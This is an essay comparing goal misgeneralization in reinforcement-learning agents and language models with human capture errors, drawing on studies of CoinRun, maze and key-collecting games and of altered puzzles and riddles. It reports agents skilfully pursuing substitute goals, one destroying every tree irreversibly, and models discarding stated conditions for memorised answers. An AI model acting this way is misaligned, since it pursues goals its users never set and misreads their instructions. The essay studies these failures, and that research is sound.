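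An agent in a new environment may get stuck or move at random, which is a capability failure. In goal misgeneralization, the agent also earns little reward, but it acts skilfully, as if it were trying to maximise a different reward. This can happen even when the training reward was correct. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization more dangerous, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can bring about very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

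Whether an agent acts as if it has a goal can be defined precisely by comparing two explanations of the path it takes. In the first, the agent is pursuing some goal. In the second, it is a device with a fixed rule that gives an action for each thing it can observe. The probability of the path is calculated under each explanation, averaging over many possible goals and many possible rules. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the goal explanation.

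The researchers checked this test on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they generated to imitate each failure. Some paths led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be. Others wandered at random until they crossed a memorised route, then followed it. The test gave the goal explanation a probability of more than 99.9% for the efficient paths and about 7% for the wandering ones.

The answer depends partly on which devices the test considers. On the grid, a device could observe only the kind of square directly ahead, such as a wall or the goal. A device that could also observe its own position might store a move for every square and reach the old goal's square from anywhere without having a goal. The test would probably still favor the goal explanation, because such a rule needs hundreds of entries and few of the possible rules would produce an efficient path. But being the simpler explanation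 does not prove that the program represents a goal.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. In their main experiments, which used video games, they inferred the agent's goal from its behavior.

### The coin, the gem and the keys

The games came from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still getting past the enemies and obstacles.

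The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so it did not ignore the coin entirely. The failure became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels, which would be about 2,000 of the usual 100,000.

In a maze game, an AI agent controlling a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese at random places within a region around that corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

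In another version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so location was not a misleading cue. It then entered mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line, and went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there). This is an error only if the designer wanted lines, since nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered.

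In the third game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so almost any key was worth collecting. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It made a detour to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

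Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn a substitute goal because it is simpler to recognise or because they achieve it more often than the real one. Collecting keys fits the second reason, since an agent has to pick up a key before it can open any chest.

### The part that acts and the part that evaluates

The agents in these games had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation. The critic's estimates are much like the stored values in model-free learning, and they help to adjust the actor during training.

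Langosco and colleagues examined what the critic had learned in CoinRun by showing it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without the coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the end wall.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. An actor that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. But the actor reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, into places that the critic rated lower. It had apparently learned to move right.

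The difference between the actor and the critic matters for anyone who tries to find an AI system's goal by looking inside it. In CoinRun, inferring the goal from the critic's estimates would have given the wrong answer, because the actor behaved differently. Correcting the critic also might not be enough, since an actor can still learn a substitute for whatever the critic values.

### Why the kind of variety matters

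Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough for the agent to learn general skills, and a substitute goal that correlates with the real one during training but not afterwards. Without enough variety, agents tend to memorise action sequences that work in the levels they have seen. When a level changes, they fail to do anything useful, which is a capability failure.

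The table applies this to CoinRun. The first row is a hypothetical case, and the others describe the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained.

| Training levels | What the agent learns | What happens in a new level with the coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| A few layouts, coin always at the end | A fixed sequence of moves and jumps | It runs into an obstacle or gets stuck |
| Many layouts, coin always at the end | How to avoid obstacles while moving right | It runs skilfully past the coin |
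| Many layouts, coin sometimes elsewhere | How to avoid obstacles and reach the coin | It usually gets the coin |

Varying the layout therefore prevents one failure but makes the other possible. To prevent both, designers also have to vary the feature that could serve as a substitute goal, which requires suspecting it beforehand.

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to find that feature. They repeated the maze experiment and gave GPT-4 examples of the agent's behaviour. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified the agent's failure to tell the cheese from its location. They then collected paths from mazes with the cheese in random places, used GPT-4 to choose the better path in each of 1,800 pairs, and built a new reward from these choices. The agent finished its training in the original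 mazes with the new reward.

The better reward improved the agent's results for seven sizes of the cheese region and made little difference for three. It could not correct the agent's habit of going to the corner when the cheese was always there, because going to the cheese and going to the corner then led to the same outcome in every maze.

Changing how training weighs different levels may also help. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level in 1,000. An agent that always runs right and misses that coin loses only 0.01 points per level on average, so training for the highest average reward hardly penalises it. But its regret in that level, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is 10 points. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training roughly maximises average reward, but not when it roughly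 minimises the worst regret. In grid-world experiments, methods based on regret were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, but they did not always find a policy that minimised the worst regret. These methods can help only if training can produce a level where the intended goal and the learned one lead to different behaviour.

### Altered problems and familiar solutions

Language models learn from text in which famous puzzles appear many times with the same solution. Several research teams have tested whether models notice when someone changes a detail so that the usual solution no longer works.

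Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, collected 84 altered maths problems and 80 altered puzzles. The maths problems came from AIME, an American school competition, and MATH500, a standard test set. The researchers used a language model to add unusual conditions to each problem and kept only versions that made sense and had a new answer. The puzzles were variations on ten classics, most of them made trivial by the changes. In one, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. In its written reasoning, a model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and went on to the Fibonacci numbers, the answer to the original puzzle.

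The experiments focused mainly on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Some models let users turn this thinking on or off, so the same model can be compared with and without it. The table shows how often four of these models answered correctly.

| Model | Altered AIME, thinking off / on | Altered MATH500, off / on | Altered puzzles, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
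| Qwen3-32B | 43% / 30% | 47% / 31% | 68% / 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 43% / 21% | 54% / 23% | 65% / 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% / 46% | 50% / 48% | 66% / 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51% / 47% | 36% / 32% | 73% / 53% |

The two Qwen models did clearly worse with thinking on all three sets, and Claude did clearly worse with it on the puzzles. The other differences are within the margins of error.

Qwen3-32B with thinking on solved 73% of the original AIME problems but only 30% of the altered ones. Weak mathematics alone therefore does not explain its failures on the altered problems, although some of them may have been harder than the originals.

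To see where the reasoning went wrong, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of it with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy barely fell when up to about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, but it dropped sharply beyond that. When the final answer was wrong, the reasoning resembled the original solution more as it got longer.

Stopping Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words, raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 30% to 51% but lowered its score on the originals from 73% to 29%. This remedy would therefore make sense only if one knew beforehand which problems had been altered.

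A model can also find the right answer and then abandon it. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses maths problems so that they ask for a different quantity. In one example, a model correctly reached −1, but rejected this answer because a number of feet cannot be negative. It then did a nonsensical calculation and arrived at 20, the answer to the original problem. Models gave the original answer more often on older test sets than on newer ones, which is consistent with the older problems having appeared in their training data.

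### Does more reasoning help?

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found that two models that reason at length before answering did better on altered puzzles than one that does not. They made 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles, all with new answers. The best models had solved nearly all the original puzzles. On the variants, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right 60% and 58% of the time, while GPT-4o, the model without extended reasoning, was right 30% of the time. OpenAI's o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed.

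o3 and GPT-4o differ in much more than thinking, so o3's advantage could have come from other improvements. The comparison by Jang and colleagues is better evidence about thinking because it uses the same model each time. But their puzzles were based on only ten ideas, and Gemini's score did not change. Thinking probably helps with some alterations and hurts with others, and its effect depends on how developers trained the model to think.

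Clearer instructions help a little. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five smaller open models not to make assumptions or use outside knowledge, accuracy rose by about 5 to 10 percentage points. The best model still got only 56% of the variants right.

### Newer models and altered riddles

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no explanation.

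Nine models answered each question ten times. On average, they were right on 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, whereas 100 people did better on the altered ones. On about 45% of the altered riddles, the models wrongly answered as if there were a trick. They got only 15% of the real riddles wrong for any reason, so they erred towards the familiar kind of answer about three times as often as away from it.

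The researchers also measured how well each model had memorized the riddles by giving it the first 40% of each riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word.

| Model | Real riddles right | Altered riddles right | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
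| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 50% | 10% |

The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. We would expect this if the remembered answer displaced the correct one. Remembering a riddle does not make the error inevitable, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but got more than twice as many altered ones right, and the study does not explain why.

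Fascendini and colleagues state that no model used a thinking mode. But they switched it off only for one Qwen model, so whether the others used it depends on their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before answering, that might explain some of its success. The results also don't show how the other recent models would do with thinking on, which is how people would normally use them for hard problems. Models released since the study may do better.

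### A slip or a sensible guess?

Some of these answers may be reasonable guesses about what the questioner wanted. A person who types a famous puzzle with one word changed may have copied it wrongly, and someone who asks "How is that possible?" usually expects a trick. Models sometimes wrote that a condition must be a typo, even when the condition was explicitly that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi.

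Jang and colleagues tested this explanation by telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it should follow the instructions as written. The most helpful of three such hints raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 30% to 43%. The model may have failed some problems because it mistook the alterations for typing errors, but its score with the hint was far below the 73% it reached on the original problems.

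Fascendini and colleagues accept that looking for a trick may be statistically sensible if nearly all riddle-like questions have one, but reply that the models still failed to check whether the question they were given had one. Their scoring partly supports them, because it counted a trick answer as correct if it fitted the altered riddle, such as an answer that named the horse Sunday and had the cowboy leave on Monday. But a few of the expected answers are debatable, such as that a person with a full stomach can eat no bananas.

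Tests that don't use riddles avoid this problem. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and gives examples of the new rules, so nothing suggests that ordinary arithmetic applies. Even the larger models reverted to standard arithmetic more often than chance would explain, and less capable models generally did so more often.

In medicine, the familiar diagnosis is hard to give up because it is often the most likely one. *MedEinst* (2026) tests whether models change a diagnosis when the evidence against it is subtle. Larger models were no better at this than smaller ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the more accurate models on ordinary cases, but it kept the familiar diagnosis despite the contrary evidence 60.9% of the time, significantly more often than some less capable models. A doctor who chose a system by its accuracy on typical patients could therefore get one that does worse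 on unusual patients.

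## Whether a capture error is goal misgeneralization or a failure of capability

A driver who sets out for the fish shop and arrives home looks a lot like the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. The driver practised on evenings when the usual road led where he wanted to go, just as the agent trained on levels where the coin was by the end wall. On the evening he needs fish, the usual road leads to the wrong place, but he still drives well, stopping at red lights, giving way to cyclists and parking neatly.

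Few authors have drawn this comparison directly. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization with human evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about substitutes such as food and love. That analogy concerns people's lasting desires rather than their accidental actions. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* comes closer. It suggests that an AI system might learn quick reflexes for a task before it learns to plan, and that future systems could therefore show weakness of will. But someone who eats a whole bag of crisps against their better judgement usually knows what they are doing, whereas the driver making a capture error does not.

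The driver seems to meet the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). A system shows goal misgeneralization if, in a new situation, it is capable of achieving the intended goal but its behaviour fits a different goal instead. It need not represent a goal internally or want anything. The driver could have driven to the fish shop, but he took a route that was a good way to get home.

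Langosco and colleagues' definition does not require the system to be capable of the intended goal. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt, would make it do the task well. For the driver, hearing the word "fish" at the junction would be enough. If he had not known where the shop was, his error would have been a capability failure.

Neither psychology nor AI research has an agreed way to decide whether a human slip counts as goal misgeneralization. Four questions seem useful: whether the person copes with obstacles on the way to the wrong place, whether they hold the right goal, how often the error happens, and how feedback affects it. These questions are a proposal that draws on both fields.

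### The driver at the roadworks

Suppose the driver misses the turn to the fish shop and then finds the road home closed, with no diversion signs. If he gets round the closure through streets he seldom uses, still without thinking of the fish, he is acting as if home were his goal. If he has been driving by rote, he has no next step, and he may sit at the barrier or circle back to it. He is then like the agent in Langosco and colleagues' grid when it wandered until it crossed a memorised route.

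Roadworks make it possible to tell a driver who is aiming for home from one who is repeating a memorised sequence of turns, because they force both onto unfamiliar streets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the way home has four junctions with three exits each, and that a driver aiming for home takes the right exit 90% of the time. He gets all four right with a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. On the usual road, a driver repeating the sequence could do equally well, so arriving home is no evidence of aiming for it. On unfamiliar streets the sequence is useless, and a driver who chooses at random gets all four right with a probability of 1/81, or about 1.2%. Arriving home is then about 53 times as likely for the driver who is aiming for it.

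Diversion signs would spoil the test because a driver could follow them with no destination in mind. A monthly closure would too, because the driver would have a second routine for it.

By this standard, the maze agent looks more goal-directed than a driver who met no obstacles, because it reached the corner even in new mazes, where it had to find new routes. The CoinRun agent is a less clear case, because the rule "keep moving right and get past whatever is in the way" could explain its behavior without a destination.

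Psychologists make a similar distinction. According to Wood et al., an active goal brings to mind several ways of reaching it, so a hungry person who wants comfort might choose pizza, fried chicken or pie, whereas a habit is tied to one response in one setting. They describe an experiment in which frequent runners recognised words such as "jogging" faster after the names of places where they usually ran were flashed too briefly to notice. Seeing their own goals for running did not speed up recognition, although it did for occasional runners. This suggests that places cue a strong habit directly, and that the captured driver is closer to acting by rote. But the experiment measured how fast runners recognised words, not what they do when their usual path is closed.

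An obstacle can also remind someone of their original intention. When the professor in Wood et al.'s example reaches the door he has used for years, the barrier makes him think about where he is going, and he heads for another entrance. A closed road might also remind the driver of the fish. He would then turn round, and we would not learn whether he had been aiming for home. A driving simulator could show how often people find another way home, get stuck or remember the errand.

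### Who holds the right goal

The driver meant to buy fish, and he would probably have said so if a passenger had asked. He recognises his error outside his house. The people who trained the CoinRun agent intended it to get the coin, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that the agent itself meant to and forgot. Langosco and colleagues also note that goal misgeneralization can happen in a system that has not learned any internal process for pursuing an objective.

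Mylopoulos defines a slip as a failure to carry out one's own present intention correctly. Someone who meant to take out the rubbish after dinner but settles on the couch with a book may have changed their mind, in which case they have not slipped. By this definition, the CoinRun agent cannot slip unless it intends to reach the coin.

Errors by language models are harder to classify because users can put the intended goal into the input. Shah and colleagues gave DeepMind's large language model Gopher ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions were to give the value once it knew all the variables.

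This is closer to a capture error than anything in CoinRun, because Gopher had the right instruction but followed a more practised pattern. But an instruction in the input is not necessarily an intention, and the experiment does not show whether Gopher would have recognised its question as an error. Gopher is an old model, and newer ones may not do this.

The fruit game may be the closest human parallel to CoinRun, if De Houwer and colleagues are right that participants were working for points and not fruit. In that case, participants learned a goal that matched the experimenters' goal during training but not in the test. They were not slipping, because they did what they meant to do.

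### How often the error happens

The driver presumably buys his fish on most evenings when he means to. The AI agents failed much more regularly. When Langosco and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points, the agents consistently learned the same wrong behaviour.

Agreement between training runs is more like agreement between different people than between one person's actions on different evenings. The two cases are similar in that respect, since nearly everyone makes capture errors. They differ within a single person or agent. The video-game agents were feedforward networks, which respond to what is on the screen and carry nothing over from one moment to the next, so they had no intention that could fade and no train of thought that could distract them.

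However, a partly wrong goal can also cause occasional errors, without any lapse of attention. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small world where shields protected it from monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It also collected apples, but fewer than an agent trained on long episodes. It had apparently learned a mixture of the right goal, collecting apples, and a wrong one, collecting shields.

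The factors that change an error rate are therefore more informative than the rate itself. Slightly more varied training made the CoinRun failure much rarer, so its cause lay in the training. Human slips can become more common with no change in training. *Causal role of the inferolateral prefrontal cortex* reports that one pattern of magnetic pulses to part of the front of the brain doubled the percentage of slips in a slips-of-action task, compared with two other patterns and no stimulation. The increase came mainly from standard trials, which both habit and goal-directed control can govern, and not from the trials that researchers assume depend mostly on habit. We would expect this if the pulses had weakened goal-directed control and left habits unchanged.

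### What feedback does

In Shah and colleagues' clearest example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time, and it learned to do so by following an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing points. The agent could observe its own past reward, so it could have stopped following after the first loss and tried other orders.

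The driver has less evidence of his error, since he sees no sign of it on the route home until he arrives, and then one look is enough for him to notice. The agent had a sign of its error from early on and did not use it. This contrast is better evidence of a real difference than the error rates, because it does not depend on how hard the researchers made the task.

People sometimes ignore feedback too. Wood et al. describe an experiment in which people put under stress kept making their usual choice after it stopped being rewarded, while unstressed people tried alternatives.

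Feedback can correct the present act without changing the routine behind it. The driver turns round at once but may make the same error next month. After Britain banned smoking in pubs, habitual smokers reported that they still started to light up there out of habit, even though they knew about the ban.

An agent that continues to learn shows the opposite pattern. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before feedback taught it to leave some standing. In versions where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent still cut them all down and could never recover.

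### Capture errors as misgeneralization

If we judge by behaviour, a capture error is goal misgeneralization in a person. The best support for this view comes from the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska, though they were writing about habits, not AI. Discover's *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?* quotes their account of the driver who misses the shop. They suggest that he has two competing goals, and that the familiar situation activates the goal of going home. This goal may be more automatic than the goal of shopping and override it unless he exerts enough control. The article calls this explanation ingenious but does not fully accept it.

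The roadworks example partly answers Wood et al.'s objection that nothing could refute a theory of hidden goals. If captured drivers have a goal of going home, they should find a new route when the old one is closed. If they usually got stuck at the barrier instead, that would be evidence against the theory.

The dispute over laboratory habits bears on this position because practice rarely made people less sensitive to devaluation, which suggests that even well-practised responses depend on their outcomes. The driver at the fish-shop junction fits this, because they still want to go home on most days. The person who absent-mindedly drives to their old office is harder to explain, since they no longer have any reason to go there.

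A defender could reply that this person still wants to get to work and is using outdated information about where work is. That would save the idea that slips are goal-directed, but it would make this slip a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the difference matters in AI systems that plan. Improving a system's model of how the world works should reduce capability failures. But if its model of what is worth pursuing is biased, the same improvement could make matters worse, because the system would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Up-to-date information would help the person heading for the old office, but a driver whose goal was to go home would only use a better map to get home sooner.

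### Capture errors as failures of control

Mylopoulos argues that people who slip have a sound intention but fail to keep the task in mind when they act. She supports this with an experiment by Tom Manly and colleagues, who showed people a series of digits and asked them to press a key for every digit except 3. People who reported more everyday slips did worse. This link weakened when the digits came faster or the blocks were shorter, even though people still had to hold back at each 3. She concludes that the experiment mainly tested the ability to keep the task in mind rather than to suppress a response.

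The laboratory dispute partly supports this position. Linnebank and colleagues argue that the slips-of-action task probably measures goal-directed control more than habit, because people practise so little. They cite a study in which the condition of the brain network associated with goal-directed control explained 50% of the variation in scores, compared with 23% to 34% for the network associated with habit. But if the task barely trains a habit, it cannot show that habits matter little in the slips people make after years of practice.

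A lapse of control also explains only why the driver did not turn off, not why he went home instead of pulling over or taking a wrong road at random. "Capability failure" is not a good name for the lapse either. The driver drove competently towards a destination, and he was capable of the intended drive by Shah and colleagues' criterion, since a one-word reminder would have sent him to the shop.

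### A routine that runs on and a monitor that misses it

A combined account explains both where the driver ends up and on which evenings the error happens. He learned the routine on evenings when the usual route took him where he wanted to go, and it still takes him there when he means to go somewhere else. The error happens on evenings when a separate monitor, which holds his intention and would normally interrupt the routine, fails to do so.

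Wood et al. describe a study that fits this account. People reported during the day how they had tried to resist unwanted behaviour. Watching themselves closely helped them resist strong habits but not temptations. Distracting themselves helped with temptations but not with habits, apparently because the habit continued without their attention. If a capture error came from a competing desire to go home, we would expect distraction to weaken it, as it weakens a temptation. However, the people in the study knew which habit they were resisting, and the driver does not.

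The experiments on time pressure also fit this account, since the routine seems to be ready first and a slower process has to overrule it. The account matches the evidence best, but it is also the easiest to adjust to explain any result, because any slip could come from a strong routine or a weak monitor. Researchers therefore have to measure the strength of each separately from the slip.

It also leaves open whether the routine has a goal. If captured drivers found new ways home round the roadworks, the routine would show goal misgeneralization in the full sense. If they got stuck, it would be closer to a memorised route that had not yet been blocked.

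The AI work closest to the idea of a failed monitor is Zhao (2025), *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Zhao found that most planning agents that generate their own targets trust them even when they are impossible to reach. He added an evaluator that rejects such targets, inspired by how the human brain rejects delusional intentions, and it significantly improved the performance of several kinds of agent. This evaluator would not catch the driver's error, because home is reachable. A monitor for capture errors has to compare the target with what the person meant to do, and an agent like the one in CoinRun may have no such intention.

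### What follows for AI systems

Human capture errors are a reasonable guide to where an AI system may go wrong. Errors are likely where a cue and the intended goal always went together during practice but can separate in use, and skill at the usual task does not prevent them. A developer could look for such places much as an aircraft designer looks for levers that pilots might confuse.

Calling an AI system's error a slip is a poor guide to how the system will recover, because it implies that the system has the right goal and needs only a reminder. The agent that followed the wrong partner kept doing so even though it could observe its losses throughout. Different training helped the CoinRun agents.

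Developers can test this in systems that take instructions in words by repeating the instruction just before the task departs from the usual one. If that prevents the error, the system at least resembles the driver at the fish-shop junction in needing only a reminder. Asking the system afterwards what the task was gives weaker evidence, because it may state the task correctly even if that knowledge didn't guide its actions.

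Human slips are also easier to catch because two people seldom make the same one at the same time. A pilot who raises the flaps by mistake usually has a colleague who is not distracted at that moment. Copies of a trained agent share the same policy, so a situation that misleads one is likely to mislead the others, and a second copy would be a poor check on the first.
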